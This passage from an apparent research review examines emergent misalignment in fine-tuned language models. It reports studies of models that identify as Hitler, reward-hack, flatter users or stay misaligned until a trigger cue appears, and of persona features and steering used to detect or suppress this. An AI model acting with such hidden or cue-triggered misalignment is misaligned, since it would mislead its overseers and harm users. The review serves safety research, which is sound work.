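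The result resembles that of the classroom control, but in a more realistic setting. A model with permission to cheat can do so without being dishonest, so the inference account predicts less spread. MacDiarmid's group, however, explained the result by association, saying that pretraining text links cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour and that permission interrupts that link.

Critics objected in 2026 that studies of this kind can mistake behaviour tied to the training context for reduced spread, because the training prompt contains a special instruction and the test prompt doesn't. *Conditional misalignment* tested this with the Hitler data by adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts. When tested without the instruction, seven of ten models called themselves Hitler at most 1% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained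 without it. When the researchers added the instruction to the test prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

Instructions with the opposite meaning could have a similar effect. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" made some models identify as Hitler, and so did prompts that shared only a few words with the original. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a made-up marker that was supposed to confine bad behaviour. Prompts that negated the instruction containing the marker often still produced misaligned answers, although the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. If the models had understood the instruction as an explanation of the bad behaviour, reversing its meaning should have mattered more. Similarly, in *Negation Neglect*, warnings that a claim was false did little to stop models from learning it.

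The objection does not show that inoculation only hides the problem. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, an irrelevant instruction also changed the training context but did not reduce misalignment. The result also depends on which model wrote the training answers. *Conditional misalignment* trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction to do so in every training prompt. With the same instruction in the test prompt, 21.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In the second case, neither a similar but harmless instruction nor one with the opposite meaning produced any misaligned answers.

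Written reasoning also helped. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate with the original instruction was 18.4% after training on answers from a model that did not reason first, 6.3% after training on only the final answers of a model that did, and 3.1% when the training data included the reasoning too. Such reasoning might include a statement that the user wants a wrong answer, which would give the model a harmless explanation for each example.

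Permission may have worked well for Anthropic's models because they wrote their own answers and reasoned before giving them. When MacDiarmid's group instead added the permission to existing transcripts and fine-tuned a model on them, misalignment remained, especially on tasks where the model acted as an agent. The group also tried ordinary safety training, using chat-like prompts, on models that had learned to hack. Afterwards, these models showed no misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained in some agent tasks.

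## Experiments on whether leakage falls with distance from the training data

The associative account predicts that leakage will weaken as prompts get further from the training data, whereas a general malicious character could affect answers to any prompt. Li and colleagues tested this on hundreds of ordinary user prompts. They argue that emergent misalignment is a normal case of learning from data, and that where it will appear can be predicted from a prompt's distance from the training data.

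### How to measure the distance

Li and colleagues fine-tuned six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. Because the eight main questions from Betley's group are too few to show a trend, Li's group took 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Many of these prompts give a model no opportunity to answer harmfully, so they told another model to be evil, had it answer all 2,000, and kept the 822 prompts whose answers GPT-5.4 rated above 50 out of 100 for evilness.

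They then proceeded in five steps:

1. They ran the original model on the training prompts and recorded its internal activations at the last token of each prompt, in one of the middle layers.
2. They averaged these lists of numbers to get the centroid, which is the centre of the training data.
3. They ran the original model on each test prompt, recorded the same activations, and subtracted their cosine similarity to the centroid from 1 to get the distance.
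4. They fine-tuned the model, had it answer the test prompts, and had GPT-5.4 rate each answer from 0 to 100.
5. They sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into bins of at most 20, and averaged the ratings in each bin.

Suppose two training prompts gave activations of (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their centroid is (3.5, 3.5). A test prompt at (6, 8) has a cosine distance of 0.01 from the centroid, and one at (4, −3) has a distance of 0.86.

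The rank correlation between a bin's distance and its average rating had a mean of −0.73 across the 12 combinations. A value of −1 would mean that every bin was rated less harmful than all the bins closer to the training data. Before fine-tuning, the mean correlation was −0.07, so the trend came from the training and not from the models already giving worse answers to some prompts.

### How strong is the relationship?

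A correlation between averages can be much stronger than the correlation between individual cases, because averaging 20 prompts cancels most of their other differences. The ordinary correlation, calculated from the ratings rather than their ranks, was −0.72. If harm falls in a straight line with distance and everything else is random noise, a correlation of −0.72 between averages of 20 corresponds to only about −0.22 between single prompts. Distance would then explain about 5% of the variation from one prompt to the next, so even a real trend would be a poor guide to any particular prompt.

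Some of the remaining variation is measurement error. Each prompt received a single answer, and when Li and colleagues rated 200 answers by hand, their ratings correlated with GPT-5.4's at only 0.60. They consider this good enough because other language models agreed with GPT-5.4 to about the same extent.

The headline figure also uses the layer that gave the strongest correlation for each model, which exaggerates the effect somewhat. Li and colleagues reply that the correlation appears in many layers. They found it with the unfiltered 2,000 prompts as well. It did depend on the choice of cosine distance in one case. For Gemma trained on insecure code, ordinary straight-line distance gave the opposite result, because this model's activations all point in nearly the same direction but differ greatly in length. (Awasthi's group had a similar problem with ordinary distance between inputs.)

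A more serious problem is that, for the three advice datasets, the prompts closest to the training data were also the most open-ended. Open-ended prompts leave more room for harm, so they could produce the same trend even if distance had no effect. Li and colleagues point out that, for the insecure code, open-endedness was not strongly linked to distance, yet harm still fell with distance. The four insecure-code combinations are therefore their best evidence.

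### The effects of format and wording

In three of the datasets, people ask for advice, as they do in many of the test prompts, while the insecure-code dataset consists of unfinished programs. To test whether this difference in format mattered, Li and colleagues rewrote some of the data in the other format, keeping the content the same. In the medical data, for example, a user asks whether a new exercise routine affects eligibility to give blood. The rewritten version turns the same bad advice into a rule in a program. They also converted a dataset of unpopular tastes into code, and insecure code into advice.

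Recasting the data cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. This is hard to explain if the model simply infers a character from the content, since the content stayed the same. When advice is recast as code, the drop would follow from the associative account, because the training data is then further from the conversational test questions. A defender of the inference account could answer that a wrong rule in a program looks like a bug, while the same rule given to a patient looks like malice or recklessness.

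The insecure code should be the deciding case. If leakage falls with distance from the training data, rewriting the code as advice should increase misalignment, because advice is closer to the test questions. The paper is ambiguous about the result. It reports more misalignment from the advice format than from code, but it also describes drops after changes in both directions, and a drop after the change to advice would count against the distance explanation.

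Distance also predicts harmfulness poorly when the wording of a prompt changes but its meaning doesn't. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions and collected 30 answers to each of 200 versions. Average harmfulness varied by 52 to 74 points between versions of the same question, though some of that is chance. The correlation between harmfulness and distance ranged from −0.12 to −0.06 across the three models they tested, and from −0.23 to +0.07 for 100 paraphrases. Neither account of leakage predicts that a meaningless ending would make so much difference.

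Li and colleagues respond that a single distance throws away too much information, since two prompts can be equally far from the centroid in different directions. They therefore fitted a direction v to the 822 prompts, so that a prompt's predicted harmfulness depends on:

(x − centroid) · v

Here x is the original model's activations, averaged over its answer to the prompt. This score had a correlation of 0.53 to 0.75 with the effects of added tokens, and 0.33 to 0.42 with the effects of paraphrases. But fitting v requires harmfulness ratings from the fine-tuned model, so developers can't use this score to spot problems before training, as they can with distance. Li and colleagues say they don't yet know why plain distance seems to work only for differences in meaning.

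### One malicious character or several?

If every harmful dataset taught the same malicious character, the change inside the model should look similar each time. Li and colleagues computed a "misalignment direction" for each fine-tuned model by subtracting its average activations for aligned answers from those for misaligned answers. In Olmo, the directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were essentially unrelated (cosine −0.04).

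They also removed these directions from an Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which originally gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.3%.

These directions may partly reflect the difference between code and prose. The training method may also matter. Li and colleagues changed all the weights of their models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compares this method with LoRA in Qwen2.5-32B. It reports a direction for a misaligned character that does cause broad misbehaviour, and finds that the training method affects whether fine-tuning uses that direction.

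In another test, Li and colleagues prompted four original models to take on an evil character and compared them with versions fine-tuned on insecure code. The correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged −0.75 for the fine-tuned models, −0.08 for models instructed to be evil and +0.43 for models shown eight examples of evil answers. They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch a model to a general evil character.

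However, the values behind the −0.08 average varied widely between models. Gemma's was +0.69 and Olmo's was −0.66. In Olmo, the prompted character followed distance as closely as the fine-tuned model did. The results show that prompting and fine-tuning spread harm differently in most of these models. They don't rule out a learned character that some prompts bring out more than others.

### Leakage from harmless data

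Correlations can't show that closeness to the training data causes leakage. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) provided stronger evidence that it does. They trained four small models on behaviour that is fine in one setting and tested them in a similar setting where it is not. To test the effect of closeness, they made the training prompts less like the test prompts during fine-tuning. The training data was harmless, so it gave the models no reason to infer a malicious author.

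| Trained behaviour | Tested on | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping or sharing research data | Private data, such as that of app users | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

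The models gave misaligned answers to the eight standard questions at most 2% of the time, so a developer who relied on those questions would have missed the problem.

The original models had very similar activations for the training and test prompts. To reduce this similarity, Bakman and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the average test-prompt activations from those of the training prompts during fine-tuning. In most settings this substantially reduced misalignment. The models still learned most of the training material: the loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 in ordinary fine-tuning. This slightly weaker learning may explain part of the benefit, but the experiment is better evidence that distance itself matters than a correlation would be.

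The remedies also suggest that leakage depends on closeness to the training data. Adding 50 good answers about private data to the 1,000 training examples returned privacy errors to their original level, while up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help. Practice on closely related items also gave the best protection in the sparrowhawk simulation. If the models had become careless in general, the general safety examples should have helped more.

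Bakman and colleagues wrote the test questions to resemble the training prompts, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how common such leakage is, but they also found a smaller effect with 391 examples from Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. A narrow rule could also explain some of the results, because a model that has learned "recommend keeping the data" would make the same mistake without association.

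### Gradual and uniform spread

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* supports the idea that leakage is uneven and partly predictable. The study fine-tuned two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters and collected 50 or 100 answers to each test question, which makes each question's score much more reliable than a single answer would. A statistical model predicted these scores from the Qwen models' activations before fine-tuning, and it explained 20% to 50% of the differences between questions. The statistical model could use many features of the activations, whereas Li and colleagues used one distance. Some of those features may only mark questions that are easy to answer badly.

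The study also measured how much each test prompt's activations overlapped with those of the training prompts, and how similarly the two sets of activations shifted during fine-tuning. The overlap explained about 84% of the variation in that similarity in one middle layer, but only 26% in the last layer. These figures link closeness to the training data with a shared change inside the model, but that change isn't necessarily harmful.

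Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, looked at whole subjects instead of single prompts. They trained five models to give either unsafe or sycophantic advice (that is, excessive flattery and agreement) on one subject, and measured the same habit on others. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate and other settings, so that some models learned the habit far better than others. For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a single line:

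Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate to a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The intercept α and the slope β are fixed for a given pair of subjects. With invented values of −1 for α and 0.6 for β, a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 16% of the time. If the rate of unsafe medical advice rose to 84%, the home-repair rate would rise to 34%.

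The lines explained at least 90% of the variation in all 14 main comparisons. They were less accurate at predicting a model left out of the fit, with a median of 67% for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy. Most changes to the training settings moved a model along its line, so they reduced leakage only by weakening the trained habit. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly found no learning schedule that gave clearly less misalignment for the same success on the training data. Training only the last three layers did change the slope for unsafe advice, so a model that had learned the habit well leaked less than other models with the same rate of unsafe answers on the trained subject.

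Unsafe advice spread more between some subjects than others, but sycophancy spread almost evenly. A model that flattered users about legal questions flattered them about as often on finance, security and sport. This looks like the effect of a general character, but the associative account could also explain it if the same features, such as a user asking for an opinion, trigger flattery in every subject. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure how close the subjects were in the models' activations, so their results don't show whether distance explains why the two habits spread differently.

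*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) adds a little evidence that leakage spreads uniformly. It compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, using ten pairs of fixed answers, one misaligned and one aligned. Each model's preference shifted towards the misaligned answer in nine of the ten pairs, and the average shift was nearly identical in all three models. This evidence is weak because there were only ten pairs and the medical model wrote the answers.

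### Distance from the default character

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a different distance, between the role a model is trained in and its default character, the helpful assistant that appears without special instructions. It proposes that the default character also influences the model's behaviour when a prompt assigns it another role. Training close to the default should therefore affect every role, while training in an unusual role should mostly affect that role.

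Researchers trained 120 models, one for each combination of two base models, four habits and 15 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the user's message). The habits were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy and reward hacking. They measured narrowness as the strength of the habit under the training prompt minus its average strength under other prompts. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how far each training prompt's average activations were from those of the default prompt. Habits trained under prompts farther from the default tended to spread less, with an average correlation between distance and narrowness of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

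The training context has a gradual effect on leakage, but the behaviour can also spread evenly across prompts. After Qwen3-4B learned reward hacking under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it hacked 69.0% of the time with that prompt and 69.5% of the time with others.

To change the distance, Zhao and colleagues then trained the model to continue ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt just as it would by default, before teaching it a habit under that prompt. For comparison, they matched the model's behaviour under the playful prompt to its behaviour in another role, or matched its behaviour in two roles unrelated to that prompt.

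| Earlier training | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: sycophancy | Narrowness: reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Playful mentor matched to default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Playful mentor matched to a competitor role | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Two unrelated roles matched | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Matching the playful prompt to the default made all three habits spread more widely. In the last row, however, narrowness fell by 9 points for sycophancy and rose by 7.5 points for reward hacking even though the distance barely changed. Extra training therefore affects narrowness separately from distance.

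A shared default character would explain these results, but simple geometry might too. If the default lies near the middle of all the prompts, anything close to it is also fairly close to the rest. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test whether a habit learned in an unusual role spreads to similar roles that are just as far from the default.

### Misalignment that returns with a cue

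If leakage depends on closeness to the training data, a model can look safe just because the test prompts are too far from that data. *Conditional misalignment* reports several examples. In one, researchers fine-tuned models on recipes, where those with fish included a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

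Mixing insecure code with ordinary conversations had a similar result. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time on standard tests, but 25% of the time when told to put its answers in a code template. Training on 10,000 good conversations after the insecure code instead left a rate of about 0.4% even with the template.

People's memories also depend on cues. Someone who can't recall a word from a list may remember it when they hear its category or return to the room where they studied it. A memory may therefore remain even if someone can't recall it without a cue. Similarly, a model may retain a bad behaviour even if it passes a standard test.

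The comparison is limited because a cue usually helps a person recover what they studied, but the fish cue brought out harmful answers unrelated to recipes. In this respect the model is more like someone who, given a cue, recalls the critical lure along with the list. The cues that work for models can also be odd. For example, an instruction with the opposite meaning brought back the Hitler character.

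The inference account can also explain the fish result. A mixture of good and bad recipes is evidence of an author who is malicious only about fish, and such an author might behave badly in any conversation about the sea. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tests whether this contrast between good and bad examples is necessary. It trained three models only on harmful examples with a trigger, and argues that the trigger alone is enough to contain the misalignment. If so, the models can learn where the bad behaviour belongs without good examples, which fits the association account better than the inference account.

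### What a single score hides

Most of these experiments summarise a model's behaviour as a single rate of harmful answers, which can include answers to prompts close to the training data. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that one of the eight standard questions, "How do I make a quick buck?", is within the training domain of a model trained on risky financial advice.

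*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces a benchmark called EMERGE that excludes test items from the subject of the training data. It measures eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans, with 3,202 items in all. Some behaviours are common even before fine-tuning, so the score for each is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred:

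shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A 20-percentage-point rise gives a shift of 0.2 if it starts from 0%, but 0.5 if it starts from 60%. This scoring makes the shift for deception look large, because the original models already gave deceptive answers 46% to 70% of the time.

The researchers trained eight open models on each of 13 datasets. The rate on the eight standard questions tracked the average shift fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.84 across the 104 fine-tuned models, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, the largest difference in any one behaviour had a median of 0.28, four times what chance would produce. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code and training on a set of wrong maths answers both gave a score of zero on the standard questions, but the insecure code shifted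 discrimination by 0.18 and the maths answers shifted deception by 0.31.

If every dataset led the model to infer the same malicious character, these behaviours should rise together in much the same proportions each time. The different patterns are evidence against that version of the inference account, but not against one in which each dataset suggests its own character. The associative account also predicts different patterns, but EMERGE does not measure how close each dataset is to each behaviour, so it can't show whether the behaviours closest to the training data changed most.

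The models also varied far more than we would expect from either account. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its errors may reflect damage to the model. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left part of it untouched, which may be why it hardly changed. The researchers trained each combination only once, so the benchmark can't yet show how much of a model's pattern would reappear in another run.

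## Measurements of what changes inside the model

Researchers compare a model's internal activations before and after fine-tuning to learn which internal changes cause leakage. The model's answers show where leakage appears, but harmful answers about dinner and about money could come from one such change or several.

### How researchers find a direction and test it

In the basic comparison, researchers run the same text through the original and the fine-tuned model and subtract one list of activations from the other. The result is thousands of numbers with no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder makes such lists easier to interpret by rewriting each one as a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. It has far more directions than the list has numbers, but nearly all the strengths are zero for any given text. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm.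 Researchers choose a feature's name by reading the texts that activate it most, so the name is their interpretation.

A feature can grow stronger during fine-tuning without affecting the answers. To test for an effect, researchers change the activations while the model writes, which they call steering. For a direction d of length 1, the formulas are:

adding: new activations = activations + c × d

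removing: new activations = activations − (activations · d) × d

If the activations are (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), adding d with c = 2 gives (5, 4) and removing d gives (0, 4). Neither operation changes the weights. If adding the direction makes an unaltered model misbehave, the direction can cause misalignment. If removing it improves a fine-tuned model's answers, that model's bad answers depend on it. Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, so careful studies also try random directions and check that the answers remain coherent.

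### Persona features

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared GPT-4o with versions trained on insecure code or on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. The researchers used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning strengthened them on 44 test questions. They then steered with the top 1,000 and picked the ten that controlled misalignment best.

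OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) calls the strongest feature the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this feature responds most to quotations from morally dubious speakers, such as a Nazi war criminal and a fictional villain. Adding the feature's direction to the original GPT-4o raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 57%. Steering the other way almost eliminated misaligned answers in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice.

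The feature was also a sensitive warning sign, because it strengthened when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the models still passed the misalignment test. Misaligned answers became noticeable when about 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

However, steering with one feature does not reproduce all the behaviour of a fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts in 54% of tests but caused no factual errors, whereas the models trained on wrong advice made factual errors in 61% to 92% of tests. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm and were more active in models trained on absurdly bad advice, while training on subtly bad advice activated a feature for understatement. A model that tells people never to see a doctor may therefore have become as satirical as it is malicious.

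Wang and colleagues found that the misalignment was easy to reverse. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 17.7% of the time, which fell to 0.1% after training on 120 examples of secure code and to 0.9% after 120 examples of good health advice. As in Askin and colleagues' repairs, recovery from unrelated examples suggests that the misalignment came from a general character the model had adopted. But the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, so the health examples seem to have suppressed misalignment in other areas without fully undoing what the model had learned about writing insecure code.

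The rapid recovery in *An Emergent Mirage* came from a difference in answer length, which may not affect other groups' data. Nadaf points out that the difference came from good answers written for that study.

### Features that weaken

Training on bad advice also weakens some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the features that weakened most. The most weakened of these responds to explanatory and instructional writing on the web. Strengthening it again brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. Suppressing such features in the original GPT-4o often caused little misalignment, so OpenAI describes them as protective.

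This weakening could mean that the model has adopted a different character, or that it is losing its training as an assistant. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning erodes earlier training. Giordani measured the probability that three versions of a Qwen model assigned to an answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans. The base model and the insecure-code model assigned it similar probabilities, while the instruction-tuned model assigned it a much lower one.

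The loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that never had any. OpenAI had still trained that version to be helpful, so fine-tuning could have weakened its role as an assistant.

### A persona subspace that exists before fine-tuning

Wang's group chose its features after seeing which ones had changed, whereas Nadaf fixed the directions before any fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same answers through Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker.

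Nadaf did this for four subjects, including code and sport, and kept the four directions that captured the most difference in each, which together define a subspace. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.51, where identical subspaces would score 1 and random ones below 0.001. Most of what they shared was distinct from differences in writing style.

Removing or adding this subspace had large effects:

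| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned normally | 27.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the subspace removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuned with a random subspace removed throughout | 27.5% |
| Not fine-tuned, subspace added at increasing strengths | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |

Adding a random direction to the untouched model caused no misalignment. But removing the persona subspace during training also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Its score for giving the trained bad advice fell from 0.90 to zero, so the removal may have taken away the model's ability to play any reckless adviser, not just the connection between bad advice on one subject and bad behaviour on others.

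Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, managed to separate the two. They found 20 features in Llama 3.1 8B that could both cause and repair misalignment, then penalised the model during fine-tuning for moving them in the harmful direction:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × sum of (harmful change in each feature)²

Suppose a harmful feature has a strength of 2 in the original model. If it rises to 3 during training, it adds 1 to the sum, and if it falls to 1.5, it adds nothing. Protective features add to the sum only if their strength falls. Averaged over six training subjects, misalignment dropped by 93%, while the models' success at giving the bad advice they were trained to give dropped by only about 4%. The features came from a model trained on financial advice but also worked for the other subjects. Penalising random features was much less effective.

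With longer training, however, the misalignment gradually came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched the same layer again and found new features that could steer the misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower, so broad misbehaviour evidently doesn't depend on one fixed set of features. Nadaf similarly found that removing the subspace from a trained model while it answered eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, perhaps because the training compensated for the steering.

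Nadaf's model was already an assistant, so assistant training might have created the subspace. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for persona directions earlier in training. They gave versions of OLMo-3 text describing a character called Alex as either evil or harmless, had the model continue it, and subtracted the average activations for harmless Alex from those for evil Alex. A usable direction appeared after 0.22% of pretraining. Adding it to the finished assistant made the answers more evil, although the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final one. The study did not test whether narrow fine-tuning uses these directions.

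Nadaf takes the existing subspace as evidence for inference and against the rival account that broad misalignment is a by-product of optimisation. Unlike that rival, the associative account also implies that the connection exists before fine-tuning, just as people associate "bed" with "sleep" before they hear the list.

### Do varied examples add up?

Nadaf's other argument for inference rests on the experiment that spread a fixed amount of bad data, about 230,000 tokens, over four subjects. For comparison, Nadaf trained a separate model on each subject's share and combined their weight changes without further training. The outcome was the increase in the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers:

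| Training | Average increase |
|---|---|
| Bad data on four subjects together | 128.2 |
| Four separate weight changes combined | 115.6 |
| Harmless data on four subjects together | 115.2 |

The model trained on all four subjects together scored 12.6 higher than the model made by combining the weight changes from training on each subject separately. This is the basis for the claim that training on varied subjects has a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. But the comparison is weak because combined weight changes can interfere with one another, and the model made by combining them scored lower than three of the four single-subject models. About nine-tenths of the increase also occurred with harmless data, so that part had nothing to do with bad advice.

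The separate models make the effect look less additive. Nadaf's figures imply that one subject's share of the data raised the log-probability by about 118 on average. Adding the other three subjects, with three times as much data, raised it by only about 10 more. In the DRM task, false recall keeps rising as experimenters add associates, whereas here one subject produced nearly all of the increase, though the measure may have been close to its ceiling.

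Other measures are inconclusive. The log-probability of good answers also rose, and with that subtracted, the four-subject model scored 9.2 below the combined one, though still 6.3 above the model trained on harmless data. A judge rated 26.9% of the four-subject model's answers as misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% for single-subject models, but this difference could be due to chance. The figure for code and finance alone was 41.0%, so which subjects are combined may matter more than how many.

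In the closest human experiment, by Hutchison and Balota, lists that mixed words related to two meanings of "fall" produced no more false recall than lists related to one. If variety clearly strengthened the effect in models, they would differ from people in this respect, which would support inference as the explanation. Nadaf's evidence that it does depends too much on the choice of measure to settle this yet.

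### Shared attention heads

If training on bad advice about different subjects produces the same behaviour, the models might also use the same parts of the network to produce it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026) examined attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, in three versions of Qwen2.5-3B trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

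For each version, the researchers found a direction that separated misaligned from aligned answers. They then copied the output of one head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations along that direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked in the top five for all three versions.

They next let the fine-tuned models write freely, but replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. The table gives the rates of misaligned answers.

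| Training data | No replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, so the selected heads themselves matter. The researchers also swapped the outputs of the three shared heads between models. On average, another model's heads restored 59% to 119% of the original heads' effect on the preference for misaligned answers.

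These tests used only nine prompts, and all three models began as copies of the same network and were trained on bad advice. Li and colleagues found that training on medical advice and training on insecure code produced almost unrelated misalignment directions, so a model trained on code might rely on other heads. The shared heads may also only pass on changes made in earlier layers. The tests show that the three models share a pathway, which is consistent with both accounts.

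### A route that does not depend on similarity

Some changes inside a fine-tuned model appear whatever the text is about. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared 33 fine-tuned models with their originals on random web text. The researchers averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens, before a text's subject could be clear. They then inserted each average into a simple prompt to see which words it made the model predict.

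For a model trained on false baking advice, the words included "culinary". For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences alone, they included "cat" and "kitty". Adding the difference to a model trained on risky financial advice made it respond to a request for a joke about a barista by discussing high-growth stocks. An AI agent that saw these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of them. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

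The researchers think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a constant bias towards baking can help the model predict them all a little better. They tested this by restoring the original model's activations along the trace. This made three fine-tuned models worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the trace considerably, and ordinary chat training on varied material left little or no trace.

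A constant trace is the same for every prompt, but it can still affect the model's answers unevenly, so it does not necessarily contradict the associative account. Suppose the trace raises the score of the word "cake" by 2 after every prompt. A 10% probability of "cake" would rise to 45%, while a 0.01% probability would rise only to 0.07%, which is too small to notice. The leakage would appear to follow existing associations even though the score rose by the same amount everywhere. Researchers could detect this by comparing changes in log-odds, which would be equal in the two cases.

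The effects of narrow fine-tuning may also spread through the format of a conversation. Chat models receive every conversation in a template, a fixed set of markers that show where each message begins and ends. The "piggyback" study of June 2026 traces part of the effect to these template tokens, which every prompt shares, so a question about dinner could trigger a habit learned from code even though the question doesn't resemble code. OpenAI's protective feature fits this explanation, because in conversations it is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's messages. Its weakening may therefore begin before the model writes any of its answer.

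The template resembles the room in which someone studied a list, so this is still association, but with the setting rather than the subject. Association with the template can't by itself explain why harmfulness falls as prompts get further from the training data, since near and distant prompts have the same template. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* also relies on differences between prompts for its predictions, which worked even with activations from the pretrained version of a model. Associations with the template and with the subject probably both contribute. Asking a fine-tuned model the same questions with and without its usual template would show how much of the leakage depends on the format.

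### Gist, associate or character?

A persona feature could represent the gist of the training examples, a character the model has inferred from them, or something strongly associated with them, like the lure for a DRM list.

In *BLOCK-EM*, the models kept the narrow behaviour while most of the broad behaviour disappeared, which partly resembles the separation of verbatim and gist memories in fuzzy-trace theory. But people form the gist of a list as they study it, whereas the persona directions exist before fine-tuning. The constant trace is a better candidate for a gist because it summarises what a particular set of documents has in common.

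The inputs that activate these features suggest that they represent a character. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes persona vectors as directions that help a model select a persona to suit the context. OpenAI suggests predicting leakage by asking what sort of person would excel at the training task. Even if the features represent a character, training could still have strengthened them through association.

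The direction of the link could help to separate these explanations. Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning strengthens a persona because the persona makes the trained answers more likely, which lowers the loss. The important link would then run from the persona to the training examples, as in forward association strength. They found such a link. Steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona raised its rate of insecure code from 8% to 36%, and steering it with the feature for sarcastic advice raised the rate to 83%. In human false recall, the important link runs from the studied words to the lure. The equivalent in a language model would be how strongly the persona feature responds when the original model reads the training examples. Researchers could measure both links for many datasets and see which better predicts leakage.

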